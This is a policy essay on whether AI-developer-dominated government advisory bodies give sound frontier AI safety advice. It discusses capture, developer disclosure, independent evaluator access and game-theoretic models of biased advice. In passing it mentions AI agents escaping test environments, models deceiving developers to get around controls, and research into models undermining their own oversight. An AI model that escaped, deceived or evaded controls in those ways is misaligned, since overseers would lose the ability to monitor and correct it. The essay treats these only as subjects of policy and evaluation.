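# Developer-dominated advisory bodies and the quality of AI safety policy advice

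## What are these bodies, and what counts as good advice?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Governments that make safety policy for these models usually know less about them than the companies that train them, and many have set up councils, boards, task forces and expert groups to narrow the gap. People from AI companies often hold a large share of the seats. Defenders say officials cannot write workable safety rules without people who have built the systems. Critics reply that these people stand to gain or lose from the rules. Nobody has measured directly how this makeup affects the quality of AI safety advice, so the argument rests on theory, the short record of AI bodies, and the longer record of advisory bodies in fields such as medicine and workplace safety.

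An advisory body is a group of outsiders that a government appoints to give advice but that cannot make binding decisions. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) counted 31 US states with a committee on AI, 18 of which had published a report. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* (2023) lists the usual reasons for creating such a body at the federal level: outside expertise, a forum for controversial subjects, and less work for officials and Congress. The European Union's equivalents are "expert groups", which help the European Commission prepare and carry out laws.

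An advisory body makes recommendations, which the government may ignore. Unlike a regulator, it cannot license, inspect or fine companies. It also differs from a standards committee, which writes technical specifications, such as how to test a model for a given hazard, that companies may follow without a minister acting. An advisory body is most similar to a lobbying meeting, where a company speaks for itself, often in private. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in early 2024 and heard about salon dinners, private meetings and briefing events. On an advisory body, by contrast, the government picks the members and sets the question, and the members usually give a joint answer. That joint answer is a large part of why a seat is valuable, because a view that would sound self-interested if a company put it to a minister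 is presented as the finding of the whole body.

### Experts and representatives

An engineer from an AI company can sit on a US federal committee as a "special government employee" or as a "representative". A special government employee works for the government for up to 130 days a year, gives their own best judgment on its behalf, and files a financial disclosure so that the agency can deal with conflicts of interest. A representative speaks for a company, an industry or some other recognisable group. The Congressional Research Service explains that ethics officials expect representatives to be biased and that agencies do not review their conflicts of interest.

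Either arrangement can work if everyone knows which one applies. In 2004 GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found at least three agencies that appointed most or all of their committee members as representatives and then asked them for advice on the government's behalf. Those agencies were getting partisan advice presented as independent judgment, from members who had not been checked for conflicts of interest. GAO later recorded that its recommendation to review such appointments had been implemented, so the case shows how the confusion arises but not what agencies do now.

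The EU uses finer categories. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 30.5.2016 establishing horizontal rules* (2016) allows five types of member in an expert group: individuals who act independently and in the public interest; individuals who represent an interest that several stakeholders share; organisations, including companies, unions, universities and non-profits; national authorities; and other public bodies. Only applicants for the independent seats must declare their interests. If officials find a conflict, they can reject the applicant, restrict what the applicant does in the group, or appoint the same person to represent a shared interest instead. The last option changes how much readers should discount the person's views, but not the views themselves.

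### Who controls a body

Measuring an industry's hold on an advisory body by counting seats is difficult because somebody has to decide who counts as industry. The European Ombudsman noted that the Commission had set no general criteria for sorting economic from non-economic interests in its expert groups. Most tallies would count a professor whose laboratory depends on a developer's money and computing power as an academic, yet experts in ten of the 17 interviews by Wei and colleagues named academia as a channel of company influence.

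Even an accurate count of members would miss people who shape the advice without holding a seat. New Jersey's AI committee drew on 35 outside contributors, and Migineishvili and colleagues traced 19 of them to industry, 11 to universities and three to civic groups.

A chair can also influence the advice by deciding who speaks and when a question is closed. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members to the panel behind the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), but the panel gave only technical feedback to the chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Counting the panel's members would therefore show little about who settled the text.

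Control of the agenda matters at least as much. A council with a mandate to speed up AI adoption is unlikely to report on whether adoption should wait. Experts raised agenda-setting in 15 of the 17 interviews, more than any other channel. They described companies that host workshops for officials on which harms deserve attention, or that promote their own safety frameworks as the default for regulation. These counts don't measure how much each channel affected policy, and the experts were discussing company influence in general, of which advisory bodies are only a part.

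Whoever writes the first draft decides its structure, and the other members are left to object to individual sentences. The EU rules treat drafting as a separate power, and officials can exclude a member with a conflict of interest from drafting, particular discussions or votes. Seeing texts early is a less visible advantage. A company that reads a draft rule weeks before its critics do can prepare a reply and lobby other ministries before those critics know the text exists.

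An advisory body is industry-heavy if people from any kind of AI-related business hold most of the seats or have the main influence. It is developer-dominated if developers, the companies that train frontier models, hold most of the seats or have the main influence through chairing the body, setting its agenda or controlling its drafts. Developers with three of twelve seats can dominate a body if one of their members writes its report.

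The distinction matters because AI businesses want different things. In March 2026, President Trump named the first 13 members of his President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST). *White House Announces PCAST Members* (Taylor, 2026) shows that many of them are chip, cloud and investment executives. *Trump taps Zuckerberg, Huang, Ellison for tech advisory council* (Goldman, 2026) notes the absence of Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman, who both run AI developers.

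A chip maker can sell to every developer, so it has less at stake in a testing rule than in limits on where it may sell. A cloud company rents out computers and wants them in use. An investor may hold shares in dozens of small companies, for which a fixed compliance cost is a heavier burden than for a large one. Developers and deployers, the organisations that use models built by others, each have reason to want the legal duties to fall on the other. One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed warned that requirements could be shifted from the makers of general-purpose models to deployers.

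Developers' interests also differ. Two of the experts mentioned Mistral, a French developer whose co-founder, a former senior official, lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would exempt the company from some requirements. Another expert suggested that a large company may welcome a rule that turns its existing practice into law, since its competitors then have to catch up. Some companies also have several interests at once. Google trains models, designs chips, rents out computing power and has invested in Anthropic, a rival developer. Industry members with different interests may well disagree about who should have to follow a safety rule and still agree that the rule should be light.

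### Five tests of advice

The quality of a body's advice has to be tested separately from its membership, because a body full of company staff can give sound advice and a carefully balanced membership doesn't guarantee useful advice.

The simplest standard for good advice is factual accuracy. An advisory body's claims to the government about model capabilities, safeguard failures or the cost of a measure should match the best current evidence. Developers ought to do well on this standard, though outsiders often lack the data to check their claims.

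Coverage concerns which risks and options the advice leaves out. Migineishvili and colleagues compared the 18 state reports with a collection of research papers on AI risk. AI that pursues its own goals in conflict with human ones was discussed in 48% of the papers and none of the state reports. Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm came up in 57% of the papers and in 13% or 16% of the reports (the study gives both figures). The reports covered benefits in more depth than risks. On health, they scored 63% of the maximum for benefits and 47% for risks, and on agriculture they named no risks.

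The benchmark is rough, because a committee that studies state schools and benefit offices has some reason to leave weapons and runaway AI to others. The study also did not compare committees that had many industry representatives with committees that had few, so it cannot show whether industry caused the gaps. Still, a legislator who read only these reports would not learn about one of the main concerns in the research.

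A body is candid about uncertainty when it says how sure it is, where its members disagree and what nobody knows. New Jersey's committee considered the case for waiting until people understood generative AI better, but rejected it because "the learning curve is too steep to allow delay", a contestable forecast that the committee stated as fact.

The hardest test to apply is whether advice puts the public aim ahead of members' gain, because someone has to state the aim first. When Wei and colleagues asked what AI regulation should achieve, they collected 14 goals. Experts named preventing harm in 15 of the 17 interviews, and no other goal came up in more than seven. A recommendation that benefits a member can still pass the test, since a good rule may also be good for business. A fairer check is whether the case for the recommendation would hold if the members' companies gained nothing.

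Advice is usable if an official can tell from it who should do what, and under which law. Alaska's committee proposed that the state "enact legal protections against misuse of AI" but did not define "misuse". Georgia's committee urged the legislature to keep monitoring and updating state law without naming a law to update. Advice can fail this test by design and still be good by the other criteria. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* endorses no particular policy, so officials have to turn its findings into measures themselves.

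Adoption by government is a poor substitute for these tests. Ministers may take advice because it is cheap or because it supports a decision they have already made, and they may reject sound advice that would lose them votes. Advice to do little is the easiest to adopt. Vermont's committee recommended no new AI-specific state regulation for the time being, and Connecticut's recommended a permanent advisory committee. A legislature could follow both recommendations with almost no effort, and a tally of accepted recommendations would count both as successes. Migineishvili and colleagues cite earlier research in which states with AI committees were more likely to pass consumer protection laws. Perhaps the committees had influence, or perhaps states that already cared about consumers set up the committees. Either way, the pattern doesn't show whether the committees were right.

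### Capture and its standard of proof

Critics of industry-heavy bodies often reach for the word "capture", and they use it loosely. Capture is the steering of policy away from the public interest and towards a regulated industry by that industry's own efforts. The definition follows Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, who add that the steering must be consistent or repeated. Anyone who alleges capture should, in their view, supply

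- an account of the public interest that others could show to be mistaken;
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- action and intent by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Carpenter has since suggested in ProMarket that a statute's aims could stand in for the public interest. This works better for an agency with a governing law than for an advisory body, which often meets before any law exists. The nearest substitute for an advisory body is its mandate.

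Suppose developers want safety testing to stay voluntary, a council on which they hold half the seats recommends this, and the government agrees. Capture could explain the decision, but so could a mistake, officials' existing preference for voluntary testing, or voluntary testing being the best policy available. Carpenter and Moss blame the habit of skipping these alternatives largely on the economist George Stigler, who told researchers to deduce a regulation's purpose from its effects. They quote another economist, Roger Noll, who replied that every regulation redistributes income, so a search for winners is almost bound to find some.

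In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the new Interstate Commerce Commission, because the Commission would come to share the railroads' views as it aged. Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter, which scholars have cited ever since as evidence of capture, is evidence of what one interested observer predicted, not of what the Commission later did.

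The standard of proof is very high, and Carpenter and Moss accept that it may lead researchers to miss real cases. They find industry's role hard to prove even in their best American example, the board that once controlled entry to the airline business. For an advisory body, researchers would probably need successive drafts, minutes and letters showing that a company pressed for a change and that the text then changed accordingly.

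Other researchers use less demanding definitions of capture. Wei and colleagues require that industry influence lead to a policy outcome against the public interest, but they don't require intent. Even so, most of their interviewees did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI was captured in early 2024, although many were uneasy about the industry's influence. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) searched 100 news articles about the EU's AI Act and three AI summits and found 249 instances of what they class as patterns of capture. The most common were narratives such as "regulation stifles innovation". By Carpenter and Moss's standard, these instances are worth investigating but don't establish capture, because a company that repeats the slogan has acted, probably with intent, but the slogan alone doesn't show that a policy changed.

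Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak if the public is still better off than it would be with no regulation, and strong if it is not. Corrosive capture loosens rules or their enforcement, whereas the concern in the older literature was that incumbents would use rules to shut out rivals. Some writers on AI still share that older concern. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) expects the largest technology companies to shape the rules meant to constrain them, and counts this among the reasons to legislate less. Most of the experts in the 2024 interviews, however, feared weak regulation or none, and only three discussed the use of AI policy against competitors. Carpenter and Moss accept that unions and activists, like industry, can steer regulation away from the public interest.

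### Corporatism and tripartism

Corporatism is a system in which a few broad organisations, usually of employers and unions, have a regular and recognised part in making policy. These organisations bargain as well as advise. The European Commission's rules on expert groups do not cover the committees in which employers and unions work towards agreements that the two sides, or the member states' governments in the Council, then carry out. A council of AI executives is not corporatist in this sense, because each member speaks for one company and no organised workforce is represented.

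"Tripartism" has two meanings. In labour policy, a tripartite body has seats for government, employers and unions. In the public-interest tripartism that Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), public-interest groups would get the regulator's information and a seat alongside the regulator and the firm. A workplace safety board with union members but no consumer or patient group is tripartite in the labour sense, but may still lack the outside scrutiny that Ayres and Braithwaite had in mind.

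## What do developers know that governments need, and do they share it?

The main argument for giving developers seats is that they know things about frontier AI that officials can't learn elsewhere. Developers do hold information that they don't publish. In the public version of an August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled its pace. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, also read the private version. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) recounts that the private version gave a central estimate of a speedup of just under two times. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly be above two.

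In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. An Anthropic employee on a government council could have honestly repeated the public sentence without officials learning how close the company thought it was to a doubling.

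### What developers hold

Developers publish some of their internal test results, and sometimes more than they have to. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* credited Anthropic with volunteering a lot of new and partly alarming information in August. But companies can also keep many results private. When METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, from 2025, the company gave it internal documents, written answers to questions and interviews with key employees.

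A council member could summarise such results but is unlikely to hand them over. Admitting that the company knew about a hazard could help someone who later sues it, so its lawyers have reason to advise the member to say little beyond what the company has published. In the United States, the Federal Advisory Committee Act also opens most advisory committee meetings to the public. An agency can close a session to protect trade secrets, but the company has to rely on the agency to do so.

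Even full access to a developer's evidence may not be enough to judge a risk. METR (2026) examined what Anthropic wrote in February 2026 about the risk of AI automating research. On the company's evidence alone, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the catastrophic risk was very low, but it accepted that conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. It also advised Anthropic to survey more of its staff about their use of AI and to offer finer-grained answer choices. A council that heard only the company's case in February would have received the right conclusion with weak evidence for it.

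Governments find it even harder to learn about unreleased models from council members. Developers use these models internally, and a member's description of one is no substitute for testing it. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR obtained access to the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, including their raw chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. The companies also described how they used and monitored AI internally. A council member can still help by telling officials that a model exists, since they can't ask to test one they haven't heard of.

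A developer's training plans include the size and timing of its next training run, the computing power the run will use and the methods. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic gave computing and training information as examples of what it could not share publicly for commercial reasons. A council with several developers on it is a poor place to ask for these plans. A company that tells its rivals a trade secret without a duty of confidence can lose legal protection for it, and competition law makes rivals wary of exchanging future plans. Each developer that joins the council therefore gives the others another reason to say less. Developers can avoid this problem by briefing officials privately.

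Security incidents include break-ins, thefts of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and AI agents escaping a test environment. After an incident, a company has to consider lawsuits, customers, and attackers who might copy the method. So its representative may share general lessons months later, even though officials needed the details within days.

Governments may also need more than a basic report of an incident. In July 2026 METR listed the questions that an outside investigation of AI misbehaviour should answer and the access investigators might need. Outsiders who hold sensitive information can also become targets for attackers. METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its credentials for using public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they reached nothing sensitive.

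The cost and feasibility of safeguards are a better subject for a council. Officials who draft a testing rule need to know how long the tests would delay a release, how many legitimate requests a filter would block, and whether a small change to a model would require repeating the tests. Engineers know much of this and can explain it in general terms without revealing secrets. Their company wants officials to know if a rule can't work, but it also has a motive to exaggerate the cost, a problem studied in models of strategic advice. Rival companies on the council can help, because one that already runs a safeguard cheaply may contradict another that calls it impossible. But the rivals may also all prefer a light rule and keep quiet.

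### What companies put in writing

Nobody has measured how much private information developers disclose on AI councils. The closest evidence comes from written comments to US agencies, which must usually invite public comment before they issue a rule. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines 40 AI-related dockets at ten federal agencies. A docket is the public file for a proposed rule or request for information, and all 40 had led to some government response, such as guidance or a report.

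The researchers began with 13,698 comments and were left with 2,664 after dropping those shorter than two pages, copies from mass campaigns and unusable files. They used a language model to extract the citations, then compared the number of citations across types of commenter at equal comment length, adjusting for organisations that commented repeatedly and for differences between dockets. A business comment of typical length had about four citations. The last column below multiplies that figure by each group's ratio.

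| Type of commenter | Citations relative to business, at equal length | Expected citations in a comment of typical length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Individual | 0.62 | 2.5 |
| Business | 1.00 | 4.0 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 | 6.7 |
| Government body | 2.15 | 8.6 |
| Civil society | 2.32 | 9.3 |
| University | 2.40 | 9.6 |

The differences among the last four groups are too small to be reliable, but all four clearly cited more than businesses did. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses, and civil society groups more than three times as many. Trade associations cited roughly as much research as businesses but over three times as many legal sources. Tran and colleagues suspect that firms write from experience while their associations make the legal case. If so, the figure for businesses alone understates what industry as a whole submits to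 regulators.

About half of the business comments cited the company's own material, and the other groups cited their own about as often. The researchers had expected businesses to do this more than others, as an earlier study had found among food companies. Just 38 commenters accounted for 55% of all self-citations: 13 civil society groups, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations.

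Preprints, which are papers not yet peer reviewed, made up 42% of all citations to research. Their share did not differ reliably between groups either. A gap appeared only in self-citations, of which preprints made up 64% for businesses, 49% for civil society and 39% for universities. This was an exploratory check on only 117 business citations. Tran and colleagues also write in their discussion that businesses cite their own research most often, but this contradicts their own figures, in which businesses had produced 16% of the research they cited and universities had produced 40% of theirs.

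The study found that companies supply less documented evidence in written comments than their critics do. This weakens one version of the capture argument, in which companies overwhelm regulators with technical evidence that nobody else can match. But "business" in the study means firms of every kind, so the figures don't isolate frontier developers. The researchers also could not tell what effect any citation had on a regulator, and they filed many sources under "websites" without knowing what those sources contained. Some may well be developers' technical reports.

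These figures have a more basic problem as a measure of what developers share. Citations normally point to material that other people can look up, but the information governments lack is mostly unpublished. The number of references therefore doesn't show whether a comment contains anything new, such as the only account of a failed safeguard.

Written comments are therefore only a proxy for what members say on a council. A company can take weeks over a comment and have its lawyers edit it, and nobody can ask a follow-up question. On a council, an official can ask an engineer why a test failed, and the engineer may answer more frankly in a closed session. But an unsupported claim is also easier to make aloud than in a document that opponents will read. The study cannot show which effect is larger.

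### Testing agreements

Governments can learn what a model does by testing it. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has agreements with several developers to test their models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed theirs in 2024. CAISI had since renegotiated those two to fit the commerce secretary's directives and President Trump's AI action plan, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

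The agreements let CAISI evaluate models before and after public release. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* notes that developers may supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, which matters a great deal for tests of dangerous abilities. If a model refuses to help with a cyberattack, testers learn that its refusal training worked on that request, but not how much the model could help someone who got around the training. Tests on versions with fewer safeguards can answer that question better than any council member can.

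But a test covers only the model the developer provides, at the time it provides it. CAISI would not learn from it what the company plans to train next, whether an intruder copied last year's weights, or how much a safeguard costs to run. The agreements also depend on cooperation, and the word "may" leaves the choice about safeguards with the developer.

### Evaluators inside the companies

An evaluator who works inside a company can see much more. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes six people with company equipment and desks. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions but can require them to redact sensitive information.

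Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the first large result, which came on 5 November. Over eleven weeks, a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let the team use its models for free. The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice its earlier rate, but would not have been surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

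*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the information could speed up other developers. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. It also had the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they can't check the reasoning.

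Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, then wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to ask for the full report. On 4 December the company's head of UK and Ireland, Pip White (2026), refused, saying the information was commercially sensitive, but accepted that withholding it made METR's work harder for others to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, arguing that the risk of rivals reading the material was a reason not to publish it, but not a reason to keep it from a committee that would hold it in confidence. Byrne asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

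Byrne's distinction is strong because Anthropic had already shown the material to an outside organisation, so secrecy did not require keeping it within the company. It is fair to worry that a legislature may leak more easily than six evaluators on company laptops, but White's letter did not make that argument. The exchange also shows that a polite request can achieve little. A developer that won't give a parliamentary committee this evidence in private is unlikely to present it to an advisory council that includes its competitors.

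OpenAI offers its evaluators less. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms for Transluce, a non-profit research lab. Transluce's staff get six weeks of access to a handful of models, including at least one internal-only model, and to selected internal evaluations and safety documents. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for more access. Transluce may publish which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

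Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI sees it in advance and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. The pilot agreement also bars Transluce from publishing any results about internal-only models, which the public knows least about. The complete version goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the terms don't provide for a government to see the findings about internal-only models.

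Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them. Apollo calls its right to explain the limits of its work in public an essential part of the deal in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish their findings, as Constantin reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026). A short delay is sensible when a finding would help attackers, but it means that officials who rely on the published version learn of a problem later than the company does.

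Researchers quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) thought OpenAI's pilot programme fell far short of what the company had promised. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged employee-level access in September, but Transluce states that its own access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), agreed that it missed the pledge but welcomed the programme because nobody had forced OpenAI to act.

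Even generous access is open to a deeper objection. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies don't make the kind of standardised claims an auditor could confirm or refute. An evaluator's verdict is therefore a judgment, which other experts can't improve on without seeing the evidence. METR's experience supports Cotra's argument. Much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to put it together. That is a reason to show it to more people, although Anthropic is right that some details could help malicious actors.

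### Reports required by law

Two US states have passed laws that require developers to report safety incidents, rather than relying on their goodwill. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours.

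California's SB 53 defines a reportable incident narrowly. The definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Theft of model weights counts only if it results in death or injury. A foreign intelligence service could steal a developer's most capable model, and the developer would have no duty to report this under SB 53 until someone was hurt or killed, which is too late for a government that wants to prevent the harm.

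SB 53 gives the state some information about unreleased models. Normally every three months, the largest developers must send the state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of models. Officials get only summaries, so they still can't check the underlying evidence. The law exempts both the summaries and the incident reports from public-records requests, which removes one of the main reasons for a company to withhold information. The exemption also means that an advisory body won't see these documents unless the state shares them.

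### What needs a developer in the room

Governments can find out what a model can do without putting a developer on a council, provided they have access to the model, including versions without safeguards, and staff who can test it. To learn about incidents, they need a legal duty to report that covers stolen weights and near misses, and investigators who can follow up. Confidential filings or inspections are the best way to obtain training plans and unpublished test results. METR's work at Anthropic shows that outsiders can examine such material on site, but its legal basis is an agreement with the company, and what the evaluators learn does not automatically reach a government.

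Talking to developers is most useful for learning what a rule would cost and whether it is feasible. An inspector can read a safeguard's budget but may not realise that a proposed rule would force engineers to rebuild the safeguard for every minor update. Developers can also help officials work out what to ask for. A law that requires the results of a particular test is of little use if companies have stopped running it, and their engineers will be the first to know. Officials can also learn from employees who speak for themselves rather than for their company.

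Developers can share this information without having a vote on the recommendations. METR learned a good deal from about fifteen interviews, and a council could question engineers in the same way without making them members. A few technical witnesses from different companies could probably tell officials most of what they can learn by talking to developers, and it is hard to see what more officials would learn by giving developers a majority of seats.

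The best argument that advisory seats help governments get information is that access still depends largely on developers' consent. Developers may share more with a government that gives them a say, and they may want a seat as part of a testing agreement. No study has tested whether developers with seats share more than those without. If they do, the difference should shrink as legal duties to disclose expand.

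## What can a government learn from advisers who want the same thing?

Officials who question a developer's engineers still have to decide how much to believe them. Economists have studied this problem since the early 1980s with small mathematical models, in which an adviser knows something the government doesn't and the two want somewhat different policies. The adviser's bias is the distance between the policy the adviser wants and the policy the government would want if it knew the facts. An engineer may care more than the public does about releasing a product on time, and so be biased without being corrupt.

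*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* sorts most of these models into two groups. In one, advisers can hide evidence but can't lie, because officials can check whatever they show. In the other, advisers can say anything and nobody can check it. Officials are usually in the second situation when a developer tells a council how dangerous an unreleased AI model is.

### Advice that nobody can check

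*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) provides the standard model of advice that the recipient cannot check. Suppose the danger from a new AI model lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The government wants a safety rule exactly as strict as the danger, so it wants a rule of 0.6 for a danger of 0.6. The developer knows the danger and wants a rule weaker than the government's preferred rule by a fixed amount, b. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the actual rule and the one it wants.

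Let b be 0.05. If officials took every report at face value, a developer that saw a danger of 0.6 would report 0.55. Officials would learn to add 0.05, the developer would then report 0.5, and this would continue until exact numbers were uninformative. Vague reports can stay informative because they rule out small lies. A developer that can only choose between "low" and "medium" may find that the false answer would move the rule further than it wants.

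Crawford and Sobel proved that in equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour, the adviser reveals only which of several intervals the truth lies in. (Kono and Kandori (2021) found errors in the proof and repaired it, and the theorem stands.) With b at 0.05 there can be at most three intervals:

- "low" danger, from 0 to about 0.53, to which officials respond with a rule of 0.27;
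- "medium" danger, from 0.53 to about 0.87, which brings a rule of 0.70;
- "high" danger, above 0.87, which brings a rule of 0.93.

At each cut-off, the developer is indifferent between two messages. When the danger is 0.53, it wants a rule of 0.48, which is equally far from the 0.27 it would get by saying "low" and the 0.70 it would get by saying "medium". Just below a danger of 0.53 it prefers to say "low", and just above it prefers to say "medium", so it has no reason to lie.

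When an adviser wants weak rules, the government learns less from reassurance than from alarm. "Low" covers more than half of the danger scale, and "high" covers about an eighth. If there were a narrow, very reassuring category, developers whose models were somewhat more dangerous would falsely claim it, so officials can believe a reassurance only if it is vague. They can take a report of high danger more literally because it goes against the developer's interest.

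Even so, this advice is worth having. With it, the mean squared error (the average squared distance between the rule and the danger) is 0.0159, compared with 0.0833 if officials had no advice and always set the rule at 0.5. But the benefit shrinks quickly as the bias grows. At b = 0.2 only two messages remain, and "low" covers every danger level up to 0.9. When b is 0.25 or more, officials learn nothing from the advice.

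| Developer's bias (b) | Most messages officials can believe | Error with advice | Error if the developer decides | Error with no advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.0159 | 0.0025 | 0.0833 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.0608 | 0.0400 | 0.0833 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.0625 | 0.0833 |
| 0.30 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.0900 | 0.0833 |

The errors with advice are for the best case. There is also always an equilibrium in which officials ignore the developer's advice and the developer, knowing this, gives them no useful information.

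The developer would also be better off if officials could believe it, because on average its loss equals the government's error plus b squared. A developer whose model is safe can't get the light rule it deserves by saying so, which gives it a selfish reason to let outsiders check.

### Letting the developer decide

The fourth column of the table is based on *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002), which compares asking an informed party for advice with handing it the decision. A developer that wrote its own rule would make it too weak by b every time, so the error would be b squared, or 0.0025 in the first case and 0.04 in the second. Both errors are lower than the error with advice because the government accepts a small bias in every case but uses everything the developer knows. In this example, letting the developer decide also gives a smaller error than having no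 advice until b reaches about 0.29.

Dessein finds that a decision-maker should generally delegate as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the decision-maker's uncertainty. Keeping a veto usually leads to worse decisions, unless the conflict is extreme. This is a serious argument for letting developers settle technical details, such as how to run an agreed test, on which everyone wants roughly the same thing and officials know very little.

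This is a much weaker argument for letting developers decide how much catastrophic risk the public should bear. A developer would collect the revenue from a risky release, while other people would bear most of the harm from a disaster, so its bias may be large. Delegation also affects what the developer learns. In *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication*, the expert chooses what to study. An expert who makes the decision learns what it needs for its own purposes, while one who has to persuade someone else may have reason to learn things useful to both. A developer that sets its own release rule therefore has less reason to pay for research on harms to outsiders.

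An advisory body has no formal power to decide, but when the question is yes or no, its advice can have the same effect as a decision. Suppose officials want to block models with a danger above 0.5, and the developer advising them would block only those above 0.7. If the developer recommends blocking a model, officials know its danger is above 0.7 and would agree. If the developer recommends release, officials learn only that the danger is below 0.7. The average danger in that range is 0.35, so officials with no other information would release the model.

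### Adding a second adviser

Officials who learn little from one developer may not learn more by asking several. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan 1999, final version published in 2001) shows this for two experts who both know the truth and speak in turn, in public, with biases that everyone knows. If both want to move the decision in the same direction, the government does no better than if it had asked only the less biased one.

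In one numerical example, one expert has a bias of 0.025 and the other has a bias of 0.11. Consulting only the less biased expert gives an error of 0.0083. In the best equilibrium found in which both experts' messages mattered, the error was 0.0247, about three times as large. Adding the second expert increases the error because the first can slant its report and rely on the second to agree. On a question that officials can't check, ten developers who all want a weaker rule may therefore be no more useful than the one whose wishes are closest to the government's.

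That conclusion depends on the experts knowing the same facts and on the second expert hearing the first. Each AI developer knows things about its own models that the others don't, so a second one can add information even if it has the same bias. If officials questioned the two separately and acted on the more alarming report, neither would gain by lying. Exaggerating the danger would bring a stricter rule, and understating it would change nothing as long as the other told the truth. Companies could defeat this arrangement by agreeing beforehand on what to say, and an industry council gives them plenty of chances to do so.

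Two experts with opposite biases are far more useful. Suppose the developer wants a rule that is 0.2 too weak and an equally well-informed critic wants one that is 0.2 too strict. The developer proposes a rule first. Officials accept it unless the critic asks for one at least 0.4 stricter, in which case they follow the critic.

Suppose the danger is 0.5 and the critic wants a rule of 0.7. If the developer reports 0.5, the critic can accept a rule of 0.5 or object and get 0.9. Both are 0.2 away from 0.7, so the critic gains nothing by objecting. If the developer reports 0.4 instead, the critic can object and get 0.8, which is much closer to 0.7 than 0.4 is, so the critic will object. The developer then faces a rule of 0.8, far stricter than the 0.5 it would have got by telling the truth.

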